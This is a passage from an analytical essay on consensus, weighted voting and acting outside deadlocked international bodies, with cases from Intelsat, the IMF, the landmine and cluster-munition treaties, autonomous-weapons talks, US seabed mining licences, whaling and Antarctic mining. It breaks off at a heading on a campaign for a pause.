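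Fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and the charges for use, followed a stricter rule. The votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5, which meant a total of at least 73.5. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5, or a total of 69.5, but only for the choice of satellite, budget items, contracts and launches for the first system.

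| Opponents | Their votes | Can block at first? | Can block after 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | Yes | Yes |
| All European members | 30.5 | Yes | No |
| All European members and Japan | 32.5 | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom, France and West Germany | 20.6 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | No |

At first, opponents outside the United States needed more than 26.5 votes to block. A united Europe had 30.5, so the United States needed at least some European support. After 60 days the threshold rose to more than 30.5, so Europe could delay the first system but needed an ally to stop it. The United States could then go ahead with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, whose combined 8.5 votes were exactly what it needed beyond its own. The Americans had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to Europe.

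The United States had an absolute block throughout, since the other members had only 39 votes between them. Yet most decisions were unanimous. The system also worked, with the first satellite launched in 1965 and coverage reaching every continent in 1969. Split votes were rare, as with the ozone treaty, so it is hard to say how much the rule contributed.

The treaty also limited how much the majority could make other members pay. It estimated the system's cost at $200 million and required each member to pay its quota of that sum. The committee could decide that it needed more, but no member had to contribute to the extra amount. A state with 2 percent of the votes would probably accept being outvoted on a satellite's design more readily if it could not be made to pay for a bigger one.

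### Who accepts weighted votes

Developing countries have generally resisted weighted voting. Forethought reports that when the United States was designing Intelsat, American officials kept the talks out of the UN and left developing countries out of them, partly because they expected those countries to insist on one vote per state. Other countries could join later, but the treaty limited their combined original quotas to 17 percent. The founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room, but even at the limit the United States would have kept about 50.6 percent, enough to decide ordinary matters alone.

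Europe's position was less secure. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent of the votes, the United States could reach the 12.5-point margin without European votes, as long as all the other non-European members agreed. A block that depends on a fixed margin can disappear as membership grows, even if nobody amends the rule.

The objection to weighted votes is partly about dignity but mostly about control. Poorer states have small weights because they use or contribute little, so they are subject to rules that richer states write. Krisch warned more broadly that decision-making without consent brings "a loss of control for all but the most powerful players". *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent* replies that consent never did much to restrain the dominant states, which could use the many separate treaty bodies to their own advantage. If so, small states give up less than it seems when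 they lose a formal veto. But this reply is a weaker defence of weighted voting than of majority voting, because small states can at least use their numbers in a majority vote.

States accept small voting weights where members put up the money. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank weights votes by contribution, and Britain and the Netherlands joined it with roughly 3 percent and 1 percent of the votes. Blake and Payton's figures fit this pattern, showing that weighted votes are far more common in banks and funds than elsewhere. States have found it easier to agree on group majorities for environmental rules, where the majority needs poorer states to change what they do at home. The ozone parties dropped their consumption test in 1990, and the seabed negotiators of 1994 settled on chambers while keeping one vote per state.

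### The IMF's 85 percent rule

A different complaint is that voting weights preserve the balance of power that existed when states agreed on them. In the International Monetary Fund, for example, members' votes depend mainly on their quotas, which are also the basis of their financial contributions. A formula based mainly on the size of each economy guides the quotas but does not change them automatically. Changing the quotas or amending the Fund's charter requires 85 percent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 percent, so it can block either on its own.

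No other member can block a decision alone, but a small group can. Japan, China and Germany, for instance, together have more than 15 percent. The threshold protects the largest member most, and it applies to the decisions that could reduce that member's share.

In December 2010 the Fund's governors approved a package that moved more than 6 percentage points of quota shares to emerging and developing economies. It needed American acceptance to take effect, and the US Congress did not agree until December 2015, even though the United States would keep its block under the new shares. The reform came into force the following month. The permanent seats on the Security Council, which reflect the outcome of a war that ended in 1945, are even harder to change.

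The usual defence is that countries supplying the money will not entrust it to a body that borrowers control. This justifies giving large contributors a large vote, but not a share that stays the same when other countries' economies grow. It also doesn't explain why one state should be able to block decisions alone. If a block needed 20 percent of the votes, the United States would have to find at least one ally.

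Intelsat offers a partial remedy, which is to give the arrangement an end date. The 1964 treaty was explicitly interim and committed the members to negotiate a permanent one, by a target date of January 1970. The Americans expected to lose influence as other countries caught up, and accepted this in return for control over the early decisions. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973, the US vote was capped at 40 percent however much the country used the system, COMSAT was to lose its role as manager, and each state had one vote in a new assembly.

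The remedy's weakness is that the old terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. The members did not agree on a text until May 1971, and it took effect about three years after the target date. The United States kept its majority in the meantime. A stronger clause would make the large member's extra votes lapse on a fixed date, so that it could not keep them by delaying. It is doubtful whether a state in the United States' position in 1964 would have signed such a clause.

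### Whose stake counts

Every rule of this kind needs a measure of who is affected, and the choice of measure can decide the outcome. Intelsat counted telephone traffic, including domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Forethought notes that this raised the American share because it included calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Counting only international calls would have given Europe and the others more votes.

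The ozone treaty gave special treatment to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person each year. Those that qualified received money and ten extra years to comply. Qualifying also determined which group's majority a country's vote counted towards. The Soviet Union and its allies were placed in the developed group. After their economies collapsed, Russia had trouble meeting the deadlines and received extra time, according to DeSombre. It shared its group's power to block decisions with much richer countries that had already switched to substitutes.

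A deeper difficulty is that a state can have a lot at stake either because a restriction would hurt it or because the restriction would protect it from harm. Most existing schemes measure the first kind of stake. The 1987 ozone rule weighted states by their use of ozone-depleting chemicals and gave no extra weight to those most exposed to ultraviolet radiation. The seabed Council has chambers for consumers, investors and exporters, but none for the states that want a moratorium or pause. In the climate talks, an oil exporter and a low-lying island could each reasonably claim that no country has more to lose.

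One answer is to give each side its own voting group, so that a rule needs a majority of those who would pay for it and a majority of those it is meant to protect. Producers could no longer pass weak rules on their own, but they could still block strong ones. Each additional group could also block a proposal. If each group independently had an 80 percent chance of approving a proposal, two groups would both approve it 64 percent of the time, and four would all approve it 41 percent of the time.

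## The case for acting outside the body

States in a deadlocked body can act outside it instead of continuing to bargain. Those that want stricter rules can write a treaty among themselves, and those that want fewer rules can stay out and license their own companies.

The principle behind consensus is that only a state's own acceptance can bind it. Governments that give up landmines despite another state's objection can appeal to this principle, and so can a state that mines the international seabed without having joined the seabed treaty. An objector may refuse to give up its own landmines, but it is hard to see why that should entitle it to stop a hundred other governments from giving up theirs. The state outside the seabed treaty can likewise ask why the treaty's members should decide what its companies do. But a state that gives up a weapon bears most of the risk itself, while a state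 that mines the international seabed takes something that others also have a claim to.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its parties decide by consensus. In May 1996 they tightened its rules on landmines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, which people set off by stepping on them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments meeting in Ottawa to return in December 1997 to sign a ban.

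Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Only states that had endorsed the aim of a ban could participate fully in the final talks, held in Oslo in September 1997, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted, among other things, extra years to keep using mines in Korea. The other states refused, the United States gave up on the treaty, and the conference adopted the text the next day without a vote. In the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, the American objection alone could have blocked the text.

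Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of the bombs fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. When the CCW's parties could not agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway announced separate talks, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

| | Mine Ban Convention | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
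| Separate talks announced | October 1996 | November 2006 |
| Signing ceremony | December 1997, 122 states | December 2008, 94 states |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Parties in 2026 | About 160 | About 110 |
| Major military powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | The same six |
| Stocks that parties have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | About 1.5 million munitions, holding 179 million small bombs |

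The destroyed stocks are the treaty's clearest effect, while its effect on casualties is harder to isolate. *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999, fewer than 3,500 in 2013 and about 6,300 in 2024. New wars account for much of the later rise, and many recent victims stepped on improvised mines laid by armed groups. Some of the earlier fall might have happened without the treaty, since the United States had already stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992.

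The treaties did much less to restrain the powers that stayed out. Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the mine treaty. Five members, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, withdrew from the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, and Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. They left because they had decided they might need the weapons, not because they had lost a vote.

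The separate treaties may also have hindered progress inside the CCW. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, many of them parties to the Dublin treaty, rejected it because they thought it would legitimize newer munitions. Its defeat was a loss, since it would have bound some of the states with the largest stocks. But those states would have kept their newer weapons, and the objectors had good reason to fear that a second, looser standard would weaken the first.

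Unlike limits on krill fishing or carbon emissions, a ban on mines benefits a country even if its neighbours do nothing, because clearing its minefields protects its own farmers. Most armies had also come to regard anti-personnel mines as useful but dispensable. This is probably why the mine treaty attracted so many members without the largest powers, and it is a reason to be careful about applying the lesson elsewhere.

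### Autonomous weapons

Members of the CCW must now make a similar choice about lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Their expert group had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" (CCW, 2025). According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the group did so before the treaty's review conference in November 2026 but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

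The conference did not settle that either. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit such weapons. About 100 states wanted talks on a binding ban, according to Al Bayan's *الأمم المتحدة تفشل في التوصل إلى حظر ملزم لـ "الروبوتات القاتلة"*. Russia delayed the start of formal discussions by refusing to approve the agenda. It also asked to sharply limit the speaking rights of the European Union and other observers, but the conference rejected the request.

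*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, after a week, the delegates agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord. They did not commit to binding rules, and so missed UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2026 deadline for starting negotiations. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short.

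With 128 states taking part, a two-thirds majority would have been 86, so the supporters of negotiations could apparently have won a vote. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus. The majority could now negotiate outside the body, as Canada and Norway did, or work through the UN General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. The expert group's agreed elements would give them a better starting text than Canada had in 1996.

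But a separate treaty would be worth less here than it was for mines. The leading developers would probably stay out, and they see autonomous weapons as increasingly useful. Compliance would also be harder to check. Inspectors can watch a government destroy its mines, but a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. As Anews notes, public information often does not show how much control a person had over a particular attack. A treaty among willing states could still set a standard and make exports to its members harder. It seems unlikely to stop the main producers soon, but two more years of talks that each of them can block are no more likely to do so, and armies are adopting the weapons in the meantime.

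### The American route to the seabed

In seabed mining, the state acting outside the body is the United States, which wants to permit more than the body's members have agreed to. Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, while the law of the sea conference was still negotiating. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes the Act as an interim framework. The Act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to explore and mine the seabed beyond national waters. The United States refused to sign the resulting Convention in 1982 and stayed outside it. NOAA granted four exploration licences in 1984, but no company went on to mine.

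The Act mattered little until 24 April 2025, when President Trump directed agencies by executive order to speed up licensing. That month TMC USA, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, applied to NOAA under the Act for a permit to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific rich in nodules. Two of the firm's other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), hold exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority.

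On 21 January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. TMC USA filed the first such application the next day and raised the area to about 65,000 square kilometres. Parts of that area overlap areas that NORI and TOML are exploring under contract with the Authority.

NOAA has since found the application complete, but it has not granted the licence or the permit. It expected to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) reports that this is some weeks later than planned. After certification, NOAA would still have to issue a draft environmental impact statement, take public comments and issue a final statement before deciding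 on the permits, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. The company hopes all this will be finished by the end of March 2027.

A second application, to explore about 122,000 square kilometres, moved one step further when NOAA certified it in May 2026. Certification only allows the environmental review to begin, although the headline of Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) calls it a licence. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had not published the studies and other material that the Act requires, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Three other companies have applied for exploration licences in the same zone.

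The leases the United States auctioned in November 2026 are a separate matter. They cover US waters off American Samoa, where the Authority has no jurisdiction, and allow only exploration, according to Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026).

### Does international law allow it?

The United States first argues that it has no duty to obey the Authority because it never joined the Convention. It regards seabed mining as one of the freedoms of the high seas, like fishing or laying cables, which any state may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The 1980 Act accordingly regulates what Americans do on the seabed without claiming sovereignty over it.

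Members of the Authority answer that the ban on appropriating the international seabed has become customary law, which binds even states that have not joined a treaty. They can point to a 1970 General Assembly declaration that called the seabed the common heritage of mankind and said that an international regime should govern its resources. It passed 108 to 0, with the United States in favour. Nearly every coastal state has since joined the Convention. Tsioumanis and colleagues report that in March 2025 the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, said that any unilateral mining "would constitute a violation of international law".

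The United States can reply that the declaration was not binding and assumed a regime that states had yet to agree on. It can also say that it has objected to the Convention's version of the principle since 1982, and that a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming may be exempt from it. Critics doubt that a state can use this defence after voting for the principle and later signing the 1994 Agreement.

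The members seem to have a fairly strong case that no state may claim a piece of the seabed as its own. Their case that a state outside the Convention must ask the Authority for permission to mine is weaker. In July 2026 the American delegation told the Council that NOAA's notices only reported the receipt of applications and did not approve them, so the United States has not yet done what the members say is illegal.

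A licence under the 1980 Act would also protect a company's tract only from other Americans and from nationals of countries that recognise American licences. It would not oblige a Chinese company with a contract from the Authority to keep away.

### The Authority's response

The Authority cannot discipline the United States, which is not a member, but it has contracts with NORI and TOML. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations, including the duty to comply with the Convention's legal framework. Carvalho wrote to 21 contractors in January 2026. All of them said they had nothing to report, and two also called the request unlawful.

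In March the Legal and Technical Commission identified two contractors as needing "specific attention for possible non-compliance". NORI was told to answer further questions by 31 May. In April it asked what the questions meant and what their legal basis was, and the Commission's chair replied that the Commission was not in session. This account comes from ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026).

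NORI and TOML then sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. These were the first contested cases brought there, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). NORI asked the judges to suspend the inquiry until they had decided the case, and to stop the Authority from using the inquiry's findings.

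NORI's request for an interim standstill almost worked against it. Its 15-year exploration contract was due to expire in July. On 29 June the Chamber's president told both sides to avoid steps that might hinder a later order. The Authority responded by advising the Commission to stop considering the extension NORI needed, according to ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026).

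The Chamber issued unanimous orders on 18 July. It let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to follow due process, both in the inquiry and in deciding on the extension, and to explain its procedures and questions well enough for the contractor to respond. It also ordered both sides to cooperate and avoid aggravating the dispute. The Convention bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion, but the judges held that this bar did not cover whether the Authority had acted fairly.

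The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the orders as protecting its subsidiaries' rights, while the International Seabed Authority stressed in its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* that they did not prejudge the merits. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, reads the orders as preserving the Authority's power to supervise contractors while requiring safeguards in how it uses that power. On this reading, which seems right, the orders are a modest win for the contractors.

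Delay may be the more important consequence. After extending NORI's contract on 20 July, the Council gave the Commission until the end of the Authority's July 2027 session to give the contractors the information the judges had asked for. If NOAA keeps to the company's timetable, TMC USA could have its mining permit several months earlier. Greenpeace had warned the Council that imposing no consequences would look like permission. It also argued that TMC USA's application relied on data that NORI and TOML had collected under their contracts with the Authority.

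The members also failed to agree on asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion. In July 2026 Carvalho put three draft questions to the Assembly about whether the ban on appropriating the seabed is customary law, and what duties members have not to recognise claims to the seabed or rights to minerals taken from it. Many states supported the idea in principle. Russia backed a request, and China wanted the judges to say whether a state outside the Convention breaks international law by mining unilaterally.

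Others objected to the timing and the drafting. Singapore had received the text too late to work on it, Argentina thought the questions might be too broad, and Australia said that members had not yet discussed whether they needed an opinion. Many wanted the Council to consider the matter first. The Assembly put it off until July 2027, with Malta leading work on the questions in the meantime.

The consensus rule does not fully explain this, since the Assembly can vote and several of the doubters shared the aim. But the Assembly was used to waiting for general agreement, and it was slow to react to a state that was acting on its own. An opinion would not have bound the United States in any case. It would mainly have clarified members' duties regarding companies and cargoes within their own reach.

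### How an outside option changes the bargaining

A threat to leave helps break a block if those leaving can get most of what they want without the objector. In the earlier example of nine states negotiating a cut in emissions, consensus held the cut to 5 percent. Suppose the nine have equal emissions, and the five most willing to cut, who would each accept at least 25 percent, leave and cut their own emissions by 25 percent. Total emissions fall by 5/9 × 25, or about 13.9 percent, even if the other four make no cuts. The separate agreement reduces emissions more than consensus would unless increases elsewhere cancel more than 64 percent of that reduction.

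The objectors also lose bargaining power, because refusing no longer preserves the status quo. They can join the talks and try to soften the text, or stay out while others set the standard. In Oslo in 1997 the United States had to ask for exceptions, whereas in the CCW it could have blocked agreement.

By the same logic, action outside a body can undo its restraint. A Council member that blocks the mining code to keep the seabed undisturbed succeeds only if nobody mines without a code. Once an American company is ready to start, continued blocking could let mining go ahead under American rules, with no payment to the Authority and no influence for its members over environmental standards. Applications made outside the Authority already overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that it has reserved for the Enterprise, its own future mining company. States that want a code soon can therefore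 argue that further delay will not protect the seabed.

That argument is only partly right. If one company mines a tract, the other tracts that the Authority keeps closed are still undamaged, so the Authority's restraint keeps part of its value. Restraint is worth less in a fishery, where outsiders can take what the members leave, and less still in an arms race, where a state that holds back may end up weaker than its rival.

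So far the American threat of unilateral mining has not ended the block in Kingston. Fifteen months after the executive order, the Council still had no date for adopting the code. The threat seems to have united members in defence of the Authority's mandate, but not to have brought them closer to agreement on the code's contents. That could change if NOAA issues a permit. In the 1980s the United States and several allies had their own mining laws, and the members eventually made large concessions to get most of them to join, though poor prospects for mining profits also made the concessions easier to make.

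Leaving is easier for those who want fewer rules, because one government with a willing company can end a worldwide pause, while a stricter treaty needs many members before it achieves much. Members can reduce this advantage by making it harder to operate outside the rules, as the ozone treaty did with its trade bans. The Convention already forbids its members to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules. TMC USA may depend on those members because, according to Greenpeace, it has an agreement with Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore company, for the technology it needs. Its parent is also considering processing plants overseas. Switzerland and the Netherlands could act against Allseas, which is within their jurisdiction, without waiting for consensus in Kingston.

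## Whether a block protects or prevents precaution

When a state blocks a decision, the default stays in place, so the effect of a block on precaution depends on the default. Plastics production is allowed by default, so a block protects those who want to continue it. By contrast, members of the Seabed Authority may not mine the international seabed without an approved plan, so a Council member that objects to the mining code may be helping to keep the seabed closed.

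In most fields, activity is allowed by default, because a state may generally do whatever it has not agreed to give up. Most of the blocks described so far have therefore prevented restrictions, such as limits on krill fishing and the listing of asbestos. Only a few fields restrict activity by default, and in each of them states first had to agree to that default.

### The same five states with two defaults

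The standard model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), by the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal. In it, an official proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed in advance. The worse that level is for the voters, the larger the budget the official can get approved.

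The same reasoning applies to an international body. Suppose five states are deciding how strictly to regulate an activity, on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a complete ban). Their preferred levels are 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9, and each state accepts a proposal only if the proposal is closer to its preferred level than the default is.

If the default is 0, the state that prefers 1 is one step away from it. A proposal of 2 would be one step away on the other side, so the state accepts anything between 0 and 2. The state that prefers 2 accepts anything up to 4, by the same reasoning. In general, a state that prefers *p* when the default is *d* has its limit at

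2*p* − *d*.

A state at the limit is indifferent. The table gives the limits for both defaults, cut off at the ends of the scale.

| Preferred strictness | Strictest rule it accepts if the default is 0 | Loosest rule it accepts if the default is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 8 |

Under unanimity, all five states must accept a change. If the default is 0, they can go no higher than 2, because the first state would refuse anything stricter. A four-fifths vote can pass without that state, which raises the limit to 4. If the default is 10, they can go no lower than 8 under unanimity, because the state that prefers 9 would refuse anything looser. A four-fifths vote can pass without that state, but it then needs the state that prefers 8, so they cannot go below 6.

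The states have the same preferences in both cases, but unanimity produces at most 2 in one and at least 8 in the other. Moving from a four-fifths vote to unanimity loosens the result if the default is freedom and tightens it if the default is a ban.

Whatever rule the states adopt also becomes the next default. If they start from 0 and agree on 2, the state that prefers 1 will block anything stricter and the other four will block anything looser. Blocks like these keep any rule between 1 and 9 in place under unanimity, and any rule between 2 and 8 under a four-fifths vote, so a weak first agreement can last as long as a strong one.

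The model leaves out side payments and trades across issues, which can win over a reluctant state. It also holds preferences fixed, although new evidence of harm might change them. It is most useful where states have stable interests and dispute a single issue, and whaling is a fairly good example.

### Whaling: a ban that needs three-quarters to lift

The International Whaling Commission has regulated the hunting of large whales since the 1940s. It decides most matters by a simple majority, but needs three-quarters of the members voting to change its binding rules on catches, under Article III of the 1946 convention (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946). In 1982 the Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero. Abstentions did not count, so the ban needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, one fewer than it received.

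The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". The Commission was to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider setting other limits. Under this wording, the ban would not lapse if members failed to agree on new limits. Lifting it takes another three-quarters vote, so just over a quarter of the votes can keep it in place.

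The whaling states have tried several times to lift or weaken the ban. In June 2006 they won a resolution calling it "no longer necessary" by 33 votes to 32, according to *Another close call whaling moratorium*, but they would have needed 49 of those 65 votes to set new catch limits. In 2010 nearly three years of talks on a compromise collapsed in Agadir, Morocco, and anti-whaling groups welcomed the failure because it left the ban in place, the Taipei Times (2010) reported. In 2018 the members declined to adopt new commercial catch limits, according to the Commission's list of that year's amendments.

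The voting rule is only part of the reason the whaling ban has lasted. Opponents of whaling have usually had a majority, so a simple-majority rule would also have kept the ban in most years. The main exception is the 2006 vote, but that was on a non-binding resolution, and some states that supported it might have hesitated to lift the ban. Still, the rule makes it much harder for either side to change the outcome by recruiting friendly states, because a side that wants change needs three votes for every vote against it.

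The Commission's latest meeting, in Hobart from 27 September to 2 October 2026, showed that the rule can block either side. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that set out a path back to commercial hunting. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Grenada withdrew it on the last day. The Tico Times' *Global Whaling Ban Stays in Place After IWC Meeting* (2024) reports that a 2024 proposal by Antigua and Barbuda to overturn the ban was also withdrawn. The 2026 resolution needed only a simple majority, but passing it could not have changed the catch limits because resolutions do not alter the binding rules.

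At the same meeting, the three-quarters rule defeated a protective measure. Brazil and its allies have been trying since 2001 to create a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. Their proposal won by 39 votes to 18, with two abstentions, but needed 43 of the 57 votes that counted (Correio do Brasil, *Fracassa proposta para criação de santuário de baleias no Atlântico Sul*, 2026). In 2024 they fell one vote short (Kämmerer, *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*, 2026).

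Greenpeace pointed out that some supporters, including Finland and Luxembourg, were absent, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). Their presence would not have been enough, because the sanctuary needed 54 votes in favour to overcome 18 against. To reach 54, 15 of the 30 members that took no part in the vote would have had to turn up and support it.

The sanctuary's defeat does whales little harm for now, because the ban already sets commercial catches in the South Atlantic at zero. A sanctuary would have kept protecting them there if members ever lifted the ban. The ban covers only large whales, leaving out dolphins and small whales. Greenpeace estimates that targeted hunts kill more than 100,000 of these smaller animals a year. In Hobart, Switzerland proposed a resolution on those hunts and then withdrew it, for reasons that remain unclear, so hunting dolphins is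 still allowed by default.

No voting rule could make the ban on commercial whaling bind every country. Norway, Iceland and Japan used objections, reservations or withdrawal to escape it, and they still hunt whales commercially.

### Antarctic minerals: two refusals and a ban

In June 1988, after six years of talks, the states that manage Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty adopted a convention to regulate mining there. Even this convention prohibited mineral exploration by default, and a new commission could open an area to it only by consensus.

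The convention could not enter into force without the states that claim territory in Antarctica. Australia, which has the largest claim, announced in May 1989 that it would not sign. France, another claimant, took the same position, and the two governments proposed a ban on mining instead. An oil spill from a ship off the Antarctic Peninsula that January, and the much larger *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in March, had strengthened public support for a ban.

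Supporters of the convention objected that without it there would be no binding rules on Antarctic mining. Since 1977 the treaty states had urged everyone to refrain from mining while they negotiated a regime, but this was voluntary and depended on the talks making progress. Australia and France therefore risked unregulated mining by refusing the convention.

It did not, probably because nobody was ready to start mining. Companies knew of no Antarctic deposit worth the cost of working in such conditions. The other governments could give up mining without closing a mine or losing any revenue, and within about two years they accepted a ban. The United States held out the longest among the large powers and signed after negotiators made the ban easier to leave.

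The resulting protocol, signed in Madrid in October 1991 and in force since January 1998, prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. Until 2048, the ban can change only if all the states with decision-making rights under the Antarctic Treaty agree. After that, any of them can call a review conference, which can adopt a change by a majority that includes three-quarters of the states that had those rights in 1991. All of those 1991 states must then ratify the change. Members also cannot drop the ban unless binding rules on mining are in force.

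The final clause lets any party give notice to leave the protocol if a change adopted by the review conference has not taken effect within three years. The departure takes effect two years after the notice.

The case is good evidence that a block can protect the environment. Australia and France could stop the mining convention by refusing to join, but to create the ban they needed the consent of every other state with decision-making rights, including several that had wanted the convention. Their refusal gave them time to negotiate the ban, and the lack of commercial interest in mining allowed them to use it.

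### The seabed and the two-year deadline

There has been no commercial seabed mining so far because there is no mining code, so states that hold up the code have prevented mining, whether or not they meant to.

A clause in the 1994 Agreement makes this default less secure. It is in paragraph 15 of the annex's first section, in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (2019), and it works in three steps:

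1. A state whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the Council to complete the rules for mining.
2. The Council then has two years to adopt them.
3. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan on the basis of the treaties and whatever rules exist.

One state can therefore trigger the deadline without anyone else's agreement. The clause was presumably meant to stop members from blocking seabed mining indefinitely by never finishing the rules. Its meaning is disputed. Mining companies can stress the word "approve". Opponents reply that an obligation to "consider" a plan would be pointless if the Council had to approve it.

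Even a small chance of approval changes the bargaining. In the example of the five states, suppose the default is a ban, but without a code there is a one-in-four chance that mining will go ahead with no restrictions. For the state that prefers 9, this moves the default from one step away to an average of three (¾ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 3). That state would now accept a code as loose as 6, whereas before it would have refused anything below 8. The deadline can weaken the code in this way even if no company ever uses it.

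Nauru (now Naoero), a Pacific island country of about 12,500 people that sponsors a contractor, invoked the clause in 2021. According to TRT World, as the deadline approached, the Council drafted a decision under which companies could apply from 9 July 2023 and the Authority's staff would have three business days to tell the Council about an application. The draft left open whether the Council could then delay approval.

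The deadline passed without a code. The Council then aimed to finish it by July 2025, a target that Mongabay (2023) described as non-binding, and missed that date too. Nauru's government was preparing an application on its contractor's behalf in 2024, but the contractor's parent company sought permission from the United States instead the following year. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that no company had applied to the Authority for permission to mine by late 2026.

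The clause has therefore not led to a code or to any mining. It has made the default less certain for members, because a company can now apply at any time and the Council has not settled how it would respond. If the ordinary rules for mining plans applied, the Council would find it hard to reject a plan that the Legal and Technical Commission had recommended.

### Blocked debates in the Assembly

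States worried about this gap raised it in the Authority's Assembly. In July 2023 Chile, France, Palau and Vanuatu asked the Assembly to discuss how the two-year deadline could affect the marine environment. Germany asked for a review of the Authority. China opposed putting either item on the agenda, arguing that an Assembly debate could complicate the Council's work.

The dispute took up most of the five-day meeting. On the fourth day China accepted Germany's item but not the other one, and the Assembly never held the debate on the deadline. Bobbi-Jo Dobush of The Ocean Foundation, a conservation group, complained to Mongabay that one country had kept the rest "from even having a conversation". Palau's delegate, Ilana Seid, pointed out that many of the states concerned had no seat on the Council, so the Assembly was where they could give their views.

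In 2024 the debate did take place. The proposal, for a dialogue on a general policy to protect the marine environment, fell far short of a moratorium. China, Saudi Arabia and the African Group said that the draft was unclear and that such decisions belonged to the Council, according to AFP's *Deep sea mining opponents suffer major setback* (2024). Chile withdrew the draft, although its delegate, Salvador Vega Telias, believed that most states supported it. The members could not agree to return to the matter in July 2025. They did discuss it then, but Tsioumanis and colleagues report that they remained divided over the Assembly's role and whether existing law was adequate.

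These failures complicate the claim that consensus has protected the seabed. Waiting for general agreement has delayed a code that would permit mining, but it has also kept members from adopting a policy that would restrain mining. The treaties only partly explain the failure to adopt that policy. The Assembly can decide procedural questions by a simple majority once efforts at consensus have failed, and setting the agenda appears to be one, so Chile's supporters could have tried to force a vote. They may have doubted their numbers, or feared that a vote would make the talks on the code harder.

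### The campaign for a pause

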